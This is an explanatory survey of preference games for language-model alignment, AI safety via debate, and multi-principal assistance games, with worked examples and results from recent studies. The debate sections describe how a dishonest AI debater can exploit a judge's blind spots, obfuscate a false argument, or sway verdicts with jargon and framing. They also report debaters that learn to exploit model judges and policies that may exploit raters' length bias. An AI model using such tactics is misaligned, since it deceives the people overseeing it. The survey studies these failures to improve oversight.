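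A language model trained to produce the highest-scoring answer would choose B or C. But people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, and B to C 70 percent of the time, so either choice loses to another available answer. The scores also depend on how often people compared each pair. If they compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting order would become C, A, B, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

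### A mixture that no answer beats

The equilibrium of the preference game is a policy that gives A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Its win rate against each answer is:

- Against A: 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.5
- Against B: 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.5
- Against C: 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.5

An answer counts as beating itself half the time. Every other policy is a mixture of the same three answers, so none can win more than half its comparisons against this mixture, which is therefore a best response to itself. Each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, measured in percentage points above an even split. A's share comes from B's 20-point margin over C, B's from C's 30-point margin over A, and C's from A's 10-point margin over B. A therefore gets twice C's share, although A has the lowest Bradley–Terry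 score.

### How common circles are

Circular preferences can come from one person, or from a group whose members each have a consistent ranking. If a third of a group ranks the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A.

Consistent people can't produce a circle as strong as the one in the example. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if everyone is consistent, the three percentages can add up to at most 200, even with Boltzmann errors. In the example they add up to 210, so at least a tenth of the people must have circular preferences of their own.

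In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The students preferred the first to the second by 39 to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29. Seventeen students individually made circular choices, all in the same direction. Random mistakes would have produced circular choices in both directions, so these students were probably following a rule, such as choosing whoever was better on two of the three qualities.

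Later evidence is more mixed. In 1969 Amos Tversky found circular choices between gambles, but in eight people he had selected from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to them. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that nearly all such data could come from people whose rankings are consistent at any one moment but change over time. Circular majority preferences across a population seem to be uncommon. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey of published studies found them in 25 of 265 elections, about 9 percent, which may be too high because researchers are more likely to report elections that have them.

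There is less evidence about answers from language models. Kaizhao Liu and colleagues proved in 2025 that circles arise with high probability under one probabilistic model of preferences, but this doesn't show how often they arise among real raters. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, offer a way to measure the size of a circle. They take the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to another and split it into a difference between two scores and a circular remainder:

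log-odds(y ≻ y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′).

In the three-answer example, the scores are about −0.33 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.18 for C, and the circular part adds 0.88 to the log-odds of each win around the circle, which is more than any difference between the scores. Huang and colleagues trained a preference model with both parts, and with one small language model as its base, it improved on the Bradley–Terry model by 1.23 percent on RewardBench 2. That benchmark mainly tests whether a model can recognise the better answers to a prompt, so the small improvement is weak evidence of how circular people's preferences are.

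### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed training a language model towards the equilibrium of a preference game, and called the approach Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Policies π₁ and π₂ play for the quantity

J(π₁, π₂) = E[P(π₁ ≻ π₂ | x) − τ·KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + τ·KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref)],

which π₁ maximises and π₂ minimises.

- E is the average over prompts x.
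- P(π₁ ≻ π₂ | x) is the probability that people prefer an answer drawn from π₁ to one drawn from π₂.
- π_ref is a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this training.
- KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the sum over all answers of π(y)·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π moves away from the reference.
- τ sets the price of moving away. The second penalty has a plus sign because it counts against π₂, which gains when J falls.

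The game is symmetric, so both players have the same equilibrium policy, which is unique when τ, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, is above zero. Like the similar penalty in RLHF, this one keeps the policy near the reference, where it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in the model that predicts people's preferences.

The penalty also weakens the guarantee. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 24 percent of the time, B 48 percent and C 28 percent. A policy that always gave B would beat this mixture in 53 percent of comparisons, but the penalty for moving so far from the reference would outweigh the extra wins.

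### Self-play, step by step

In self-play, a policy improves by competing with its current version. The obvious method is to repeatedly replace the policy with the best response to it, but this never settles when preferences form a cycle. The best response to always giving B is always giving A, the best response to that is always giving C, and the best response to that is always giving B again.

Mirror descent takes a smaller step, with a charge for moving away from the current policy. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, derive the following update, which they adapt to image generators:

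π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(τ/η) · π_old(y)^(1−τ/η) · exp(P(y ≻ π_old)/η).

The first two factors keep the new policy close to the reference and to the old policy. The last one raises the probability of answers that often beat the old policy. A larger η makes the steps smaller. With τ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and the same reference policy as before, the first two rounds go like this:

1. The policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time.
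2. Against this policy, A wins 43.3 percent of comparisons and B and C win 53.3 percent each.
3. The exponential factor is 2.38 for A and 2.91 for B and C. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the policy gives A 29 percent of the time and B and C 35.5 percent each.
4. Against the new policy, A wins 42.9 percent, B 54.2 percent and C 51.6 percent. C now does worse than B because the policy contains less A, the answer that C beats.
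5. The next update produces 26 percent A, 38 percent B and 36 percent C.

Further rounds take the policy to the equilibrium of 24, 48 and 28 percent.

A language model has too many possible answers for a program to list them all and rescale their probabilities. Hu and colleagues instead work with the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, in which the rescaling factor cancels. Ideally, the update would change this ratio according to the difference between the two answers' win rates against the old policy. Because estimating those win rates takes many comparisons, the program samples two answers, uses the preference model to choose between them, and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the other. This only approximates the update in the formula.

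### Average and last policies

If τ is zero, even small steps take the policy around the equilibrium instead of into it. A policy with too much C makes B more successful, a policy with too much B makes A more successful, and so on. With suitable step sizes, the average of all the policies still approaches the equilibrium. This is called average-iterate convergence. To use this average, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each prompt. With last-iterate convergence, the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium, as it does in the example with τ = 0.1.

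Cai and colleagues list methods with each kind of convergence guarantee. For example, direct Nash optimisation converges on average, while iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) converges in the last iterate. The difference matters because developers normally release the last version.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Without the penalty, it is

DualGap(π) = max P(π₁ ≻ π) − min P(π ≻ π₂),

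where the maximum and minimum run over all possible opponents. Always giving C has a gap of 0.4, because its strongest opponent, B, wins 70 percent of comparisons and leaves it with 30. Tossing a coin between the two answers with the top Bradley–Terry score has a gap of 0.2. Giving all three answers equally often has a gap of about 0.07, and the equilibrium mixture has a gap of 0. The gap is easy to calculate for three answers, but for a language model nobody can search through every possible opponent, so experiments usually report win rates on benchmarks instead.

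### Training against several opponents

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace the single opponent with a group. In their main version, the opponents are earlier versions of the same model, which should keep the policy from adapting too closely to any one of them. They trained Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model with 9 billion parameters, for three rounds and used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge the results.

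| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.15% | 44.97% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35% | 45.63% | 6.87 |
| INPO | 56.09% | 48.03% | 6.95 |
| Multiplayer method | 57.27% | 52.26% | 7.03 |

The percentages are win rates against another model's answers, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2. MT-Bench scores are out of 10. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons under the Bradley–Terry assumption.

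The multiplayer method did best on all three tests, with a clear lead only on Arena-Hard. Wu and colleagues also point out that it was the only method to score above zero on AIME-24, a mathematics test, but its score of 3.33 percent is one problem out of 30. The theoretical guarantee doesn't help much either, because it applies to the average policy, whose distance from equilibrium shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds, and T was 3.

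These gains probably don't come from handling circular preferences better. The training comparisons came from ArmoRM, a program that scores answers, and Huang and colleagues point out that such programs still rank answers on a single scale. Comparisons based on a single scale can't be circular. In a second version, Wu and colleagues trained three policies against one another, each with a different scoring program, and one reached 59.64 percent on AlpacaEval 2. This setup is closer to a population with conflicting preferences, but the convergence guarantee no longer applies because the policies don't share one standard.

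### A second look at direct Nash optimisation

Corby Rosset and colleagues proposed direct Nash optimisation in 2024, in a theoretical and a practical version. Only the theoretical version has guarantees. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments its authors ran in 2024 with their own implementation of the practical version, which they built from its description. In each of three rounds, the model in training wrote five answers to every prompt. GPT-4o, a stronger model, rated these answers and one of its own from 0 to 6. A DPO update then trained the model on pairs of high-rated and low-rated answers.

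On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 6.8 to 18.4 percent for Mistral 7B. But GPT-4o wrote the model answers, rated the candidates, served as the opponent and judged the test. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may reflect answers that sound more like GPT-4o. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates instead, Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.4 points rather than 13.6. GPT-4o may have given better ratings, or it may have given higher ratings to answers like its own.

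A scale from 0 to 6, like ArmoRM's scores, can't represent circular preferences. Tsai and colleagues say that they did not test such preferences or evaluate the average policy to which the guarantee applies. In a separate set of runs, leaving out GPT-4o's own answers reduced the win rate by 6.9 points, which suggests that the trained model benefited from a stronger model's examples. Every result comes from a single run, so small differences could be due to chance.

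### Solving the game for each prompt

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) presents Best-of-Nash, a method that leaves the language model unchanged and solves a small game for each prompt. It samples 64 answers from the model and uses a preference model to compare every pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons. It then computes the game's equilibrium, a probability distribution over the 64 answers, and samples the reply from it. Because the preference model compares answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, the results can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

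Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared the replies with reference answers on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. Best-of-Nash raised the win rate from 62.9 to 73.5 percent on summaries, from 44.1 to 68.8 percent on general helpfulness, and from 23.9 to 48.8 percent on following instructions. A faster version that uses mirror descent did nearly as well. Some of the gain comes from having more answers to choose from, since Best-of-Nash picks from 64 answers per prompt and the lower figures are based on only one.

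Hosseini and colleagues also prove how far the result can be from the true equilibrium when the preference model is imperfect. If the method draws enough answers, then

DualGap ≤ 3·ε·C.

Here ε is the preference model's typical error (its root mean squared error) on answers from the language model. C measures how badly the language model covers the possible answers, and equals 1 divided by the probability of the rarest one. If that probability is one in a thousand, C is 1,000. Since the gap can never exceed 1, the bound is then informative only if ε is below 1 in 3,000. Real language models can produce far rarer answers. A better proof would not tighten the bound much, since Hosseini and colleagues also show that in the worst case every method has a gap proportional to ε·C.

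### Leaders and followers

Barna Pásztor and colleagues proposed Stackelberg learning from human feedback, in which a leader answers the prompt and a follower sees that answer before giving its own. In the three-answer example, the follower would reply to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. Because the follower sees the leader's answer, the leader no longer benefits from mixing answers. It does best by always giving B, which loses 60 percent of comparisons instead of 70 or 80.

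The follower can also improve a first draft by editing it. When preferences are circular, however, the editing never ends, because the follower would replace B with A, A with C and C with B.

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use the same order of moves to look for mistakes in the preference model itself. They trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset in which a language model had chosen the better answers. The follower's payoff is how much the five models disagree when they compare its answer with the leader's. The leader's payoff is the negative of this, so it learns to give answers that make it hard for the follower to cause disagreement. People or another trusted source then judge the comparisons with the most disagreement.

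Disagreement was a moderately good sign of error. The five models' average verdict was wrong, as judged by the language model, in 24.3 percent of all comparisons and in 40.6 percent of the tenth with the most disagreement. The game also made errors easier to find. After training, 9.6 percent of the comparisons that the two policies generated were wrong and had enough disagreement to attract attention, up from 4.4 percent before training, even though the overall error rate fell from 34.3 to 19.4 percent. Formenti and colleagues haven't yet shown that correcting these errors would make the preference model more reliable.

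Although the leader is not optimized for approval, it did fairly well on that measure too. The language-model judge preferred its answers to those of an NLHF policy 54.9 percent of the time, and to those of the leader from Pásztor and colleagues' method 50.7 percent of the time.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences, call the equilibrium of the game without a penalty a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965, and Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues connected it to NLHF in 2025.

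A maximal lottery always chooses an answer that beats every other answer by a majority, if there is one, but that answer may not have the highest Bradley–Terry score. Suppose A beats B and C by 51 percent each, and B beats C by 90 percent. If each pair is compared equally often, B wins more often in total and gets the highest score, but the equilibrium policy always gives A. Whether this is better depends on how much the size of a majority should count. A barely wins both its comparisons, while B barely loses to A and does far better than A against C.

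When no single answer beats all the others, the guarantee applies to the Smith set, the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside it. In the circular example, the set contains A, B and C. A fourth answer that lost to each of these 55 percent of the time would get zero probability at equilibrium. This property is called Smith consistency. When τ is above zero, however, the fourth answer gets some probability whenever the reference policy gives it any.

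Maximal lotteries are also unaffected by duplicates, which is useful because language models often produce near-copies of an answer. If the circular example contained two identical copies of C, they would split C's probability of one sixth, and the probabilities of A and B would stay the same. In the Bradley–Terry ranking, however, B would move ahead of C because it beats both copies.

The equilibrium does not reproduce the proportions in which people hold their preferences. If 60 percent of people prefer A to B and there are no other answers, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives A. Adding a penalty doesn't solve this in general. With a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the equilibrium ratio of A to B is exp([2p − 1]/(2τ)), where p is the share who prefer A and τ is the strength of the penalty. Matching a 60:40 split requires a τ of about 0.25 and a 90:10 split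 about 0.18, so no single setting matches both. RLHF with a Bradley–Terry score could match both if its penalty were set to 1. Zhekun Shi and colleagues proved in 2025 that no smooth payoff learnable from pairwise comparisons guarantees a unique equilibrium in the right proportions, even when the Bradley–Terry model is true.

How much this matters depends on what the 60 percent represents. If it is a share of the population, a model that always gives A never gives the other 40 percent what they prefer. Formenti and colleagues argue that it should represent one decision-maker's uncertainty about which answer she prefers, in which case she does best to choose A every time. But the recorded comparisons usually come from many people, and treating their disagreement as one person's uncertainty hides the minority's preference.

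### Are these games more realistic?

Preference games do not assume that one utility function explains everybody's choices. They are also robust to one kind of human error. Suppose that people accidentally pick the wrong answer in 20 percent of comparisons, whatever the answers are. The win rates of 60, 70 and 80 percent fall to 56, 62 and 68 percent. Their margins above 50 percent all shrink by the same factor, so the equilibrium without a penalty does not change.

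A systematic bias does change the equilibrium. Suppose two answers are equally useful, but raters choose the longer one 55 percent of the time because it looks more thorough. The equilibrium policy always gives the longer answer, even though the raters' bias is slight. The same would happen with flattery. The canteen customer steered by a default has the same problem here as under the Boltzmann rule, because the game defines "better" by her recorded choices. Raters' cognitive biases and strategic misreporting also count as preferences in the game.

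The experiments show possible signs of this. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, the average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral, and the rating step did not control for length. They note that longer answers don't prove that the models were exploiting the rater. The length-corrected win rate also rose, but they hadn't checked whether the correction works for answers this long.

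Defenders answer that alignment doesn't require a hidden utility function. Cai and colleagues call a policy aligned if no other policy dominates it in people's comparisons. On this view, a critic who calls a preference for long answers a bias must appeal to some other standard, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such a standard can't be derived from choices alone. Defenders can also argue that RLHF inherits the same biases because it learns from the same comparisons, so a preference game removes one false assumption without introducing this problem. The method also works with any set of comparisons. If people judged answers more carefully, or a designer corrected the judgements for length, the same algorithm would find the equilibrium of the improved game.

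This is a good argument for preferring the games to Bradley–Terry, but a weaker one for the claim that they capture what people want. Someone who chooses the longer answer at a glance may regret it after reading both, so the recorded comparison doesn't reflect her own standard. The argument also relies on people's comparisons, whereas in the language-model experiments described here, a scoring program, a preference model or another language model picked the better answer, and language models also evaluated the results. An equilibrium in such a game is a policy that no other policy can beat according to that judge, which may have people's biases as well as its own.

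Formenti and colleagues' game addresses part of this problem by searching for verdicts that a preference model may have got wrong. But it can find only errors on which the five models disagree. If the original raters all favour long answers, the five models will probably learn to favour them too, and their agreement will make the verdict look reliable.

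## Debate: two AI systems arguing before a human judge

In a preference game, people compare finished answers, and nobody has a reason to tell them what is wrong with the one they like. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game that adds an opponent who gains by pointing out flaws. They meant it for questions that people can't answer and whose answers they can't check without help.

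Two AI debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, and both may give the same answer.

Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska, and Bob, the second, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks, and Alice has no reply. The judge only has to compare Alaska with Bali, not survey every destination, and she can rely on the facts that the debaters have stopped disputing. Her preferences enter the game through this comparison.

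The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, because a lie would give the opponent a winning reply.

### Why optimal play could favour the truth

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 1,024. The correct answer is 172, but Alice says 173. She then has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her two counts add up to 173, at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after ten splits a single number remains, which she claims is prime although it isn't. The judge only has to check some addition and whether that one number is prime, instead of testing about a thousand numbers. Alice does better to say 172 at the start, because Bob then has no winning reply.

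Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the judge with a fast algorithm H, where "fast" means that its running time is polynomial in the length of the question. The questions H can answer alone form the class P. If an AI supplies a solution and H only checks it, H can handle the larger class NP. In a debate with one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob, Alice wins on question q if

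∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that some statement x makes H answer "yes" whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternating terms. A debate of polynomial length can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It gives the debaters unlimited computing power and takes H's verdict on the last statement as correct.

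### Random errors and blind spots

Suppose an argument has 20 steps, all necessary and all correct, and a human judge is right about each step 95 percent of the time. If she checks the whole argument herself, she judges every step correctly only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). In a debate, the opposing AI has to name the step it disputes, so she judges only that step and is right 95 percent of the time. A majority vote of three such judges who err independently would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

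These figures hold only if Bob can't predict her errors. Suppose each step has a 5 percent chance of being one that she always gets wrong, perhaps because it contradicts something she firmly believes. The argument then contains at least one such step 64 percent of the time, and if Bob knows her blind spots, he will dispute one. She is then right only 36 percent of the time, the same as without a debate. Adding judges with the same blind spots doesn't help.

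Alice can do the same in the prime-counting debate. Suppose the judge tests numbers only for divisibility by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge is right about 97 percent of the numbers below 1,024 but thinks 1,003 is prime, when it is 17 × 59. Alice claims there are 173 primes, which is one too many, and each time the range is split she puts the extra prime in the part that contains 1,003. Bob has to dispute that part because her count for the other part is correct. The debate therefore always ends at 1,003, and Alice wins because the judge thinks it is prime.

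A small experiment in the 2018 paper showed a similar pattern. The judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing the pixels, the honest one won for 88.9 percent of the images. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly spread out across the digits, but the successful lies were concentrated on claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters were searching for whatever would win, and the judge was easily persuaded that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9.

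*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a partial remedy. The post assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob, who argues against it, may overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any errors within that limit.

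The difficulty is deciding what to measure the fraction against. The judge above errs on only 3 percent of all numbers, but on every number that Alice steers the debate towards. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the questions that trained debaters will ask. One reader of the post raised the opposite problem. If Bob can overwrite a small fraction of all possible answers, he may be able to overwrite every answer relevant to the question, so even a true argument fails.

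### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail with a perfect judge. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the game with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, let x be the product of two enormous primes. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten parts, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that x isn't prime, so they know that Alice has lied somewhere, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. If Bob guesses which part to dispute, he has a one-in-ten chance of being right each round and a one-in-a-million chance of being right six times in a row, so the judge almost never sees the false step.

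The 2018 analysis avoided this problem only by assuming that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting every part in full.

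### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give Bob an easier task. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, states a probability for the claim, and Alice earns more if it favours her answer.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
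3. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down further.
4. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true.

At each level, Alice gains if she is right about whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and loses if she is wrong. At every level before the last, the protocol checks Bob's probability for a claim against the one implied by his probabilities for its subclaims.

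In the factoring example, Bob says that x is almost certainly not prime and that one of the ten parts contains a factor, with each part equally likely, so he gives each part a 90 percent chance of having none. Suppose Alice picks a part at random and says that 90 percent is too low. If the judge could check that part, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain would be zero. She can gain on average only if she knows where the factor is.

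Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that against any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average gains low with computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes that of the conclusion by at most ρ·ε. (A revision in July 2026 corrected this definition, after an error in the original had undermined the main theorem.)

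Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. Here ρ is 4, so a 5 percent doubt about each study creates at most a 20 percent doubt about the conclusion. The argument in which all 20 steps are necessary has a ρ of 20, so a 5 percent doubt about each step could make it certain that one of them is wrong. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from an obfuscated one, so it tends to reject both. Stability also affects how much training is needed, since a debate with d levels has to be run roughly ρᵈ times to produce a useful signal. With six levels, that is 64 debates if ρ is 2 and 64 million if ρ is 20.

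The proof takes the judge's answer at the last level as the truth, so the protocol does not correct for her blind spots. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future protocols. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead treats the human as a checker who makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and both rates have to be supplied for each application.

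### Experiments with people as judges

In early experiments, debaters read a short story hidden from the judge, argued about a question on it, and could quote passages to the judge. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no significant benefit from debates of one or two turns. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that debate did help. Its judges couldn't read the story at all, could ask questions, and decided when to end the debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michael and colleagues attribute the different result to these changes.

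A hidden text suits debate because debaters can settle a dispute by quoting a passage for the judge to read. An AI whose only advantage is a better understanding of the subject may have no such passage to quote. Two later experiments therefore used debaters who knew more than the judge. Both compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, whether or not it is true.

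| Judges' accuracy, before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar technologies (2026) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The first row comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The largest drop in judges' accuracy, from 65.5 to 52.6 percent, came when consultants contradicted judges who held mainstream beliefs.

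The second row comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a study of 507 people across five conditions. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

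The 16-point gain is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the value of debate. The debate group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so a debate that only made people guess again would also have raised their accuracy. Their final accuracy of 57.6 percent is not far above chance.

Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting participants discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confident judges were also more reliable. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only 28 percent of the sample. A developer could train only on these confident verdicts, but would have to discard most of the debates.

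*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style could sway a judge. In debates about four detective stories, one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit the judge's first impressions. Across 369 participants, the rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No technique had a significant effect on its own.

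Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so their result is a poor estimate of how much ordinary rhetoric matters, though training would also select for whatever works. They also found that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and part of the difference may come from the stories.

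In a zero-sum game, both debaters would learn these techniques. If jargon helps true and false claims equally, its effects should roughly cancel, and honesty could still be the best strategy. But a judge's false belief about the subject, such as that 1,003 is prime, helps only the liar. The 2018 paper raises this worry about people who judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

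### Language models as judges

Much of the evidence about training comes from debates judged by language models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that models trained through debate were less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker model as the judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

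Results like these don't automatically carry over to people, because a debater trained against a model learns that model's blind spots. Carro and colleagues gave debates on the same topics to human and model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent (not a significant change), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they were poor substitutes for a judge who lacks expertise.

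Instructing a model to hold a false belief did not make it behave like a mistaken person either. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent afterwards. It may just have been following the instruction. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used a model as its judge, also warns that such a judge may not replicate human judgement, especially on subjective questions.

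The models illustrate why a jury needs members who miss different things. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven drawn from different models, but accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

### When the question is what the judge wants

The experiments with people used questions with known answers. If the question is what the judge should do, the last step may be a comparison that only she can make, with no independent answer to check it against. It then seems more reasonable to treat her verdict as correct by definition, but only if the verdict doesn't depend on how the debaters present the facts.

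*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can produce a correct verdict on a claim while its framing still steers the judge. Suppose the judge has to decide whether to have an operation. Alice says that 90 percent of patients survive, and Bob says that 10 percent die. Both claims are true, so neither debater can refute the other. If the judge favours the operation when she thinks about survivors and rejects it when she thinks about deaths, whoever speaks last will win.

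Irving and colleagues suggest testing for this kind of instability by asking the judge for her opinion after each statement. If every new statement still changes her mind near the end, the debate isn't working. The test would detect the patient who wavers between the two descriptions, but not one whom the first had permanently persuaded.

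## Games with several people and several AI systems

In a debate, one judge decides the outcome, and in an assistance game, the AI serves one person's goal. Many AI systems, however, serve several people who want different things, and each person may gain by misleading the system. If each person has their own AI system, the outcome also depends on how the systems interact.

### Averages and medians

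Suppose three people share an assistant with a setting from 0 to 10 for how much detail it gives. They want 2, 5 and 6, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to her own number. If the assistant averages honest reports, it chooses 4.33. The third person can do better by reporting 10, which moves the result to 5.67. The first person can then bring it down to 5 by reporting 0. The reports 0, 5 and 10 form an equilibrium, and an assistant that took them at face value would infer that two of its three users want extreme settings.

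If the assistant uses the median, it chooses 5 and nobody gains by lying. If the third person reports 10, the median is still 5, and if she reports less than 5, the result moves further from 6. Honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning it does at least as well as any other report, whatever the others do. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone.

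This guarantee requires preferences with a single peak. If the first person likes 2 best but would rather have 6 than 5, she gains by reporting 6, because the median then moves from 5 to 6. The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. It stays at 5 even if the first person finds 5 unbearable and the other two hardly mind.

### Several people, one machine

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to any number of people. Each person knows her own reward and tries to maximise it, while the machine tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. The players no longer share a payoff, so a person may demonstrate a goal that isn't hers.

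In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people can have any preferences, a mechanism that always gives everyone a dominant strategy must let one person decide, allow only two possible outcomes, or pick at random among mechanisms of these kinds. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the theorem covers demonstrations as well as votes. Taking the median avoids this result only when people's preferences are restricted.

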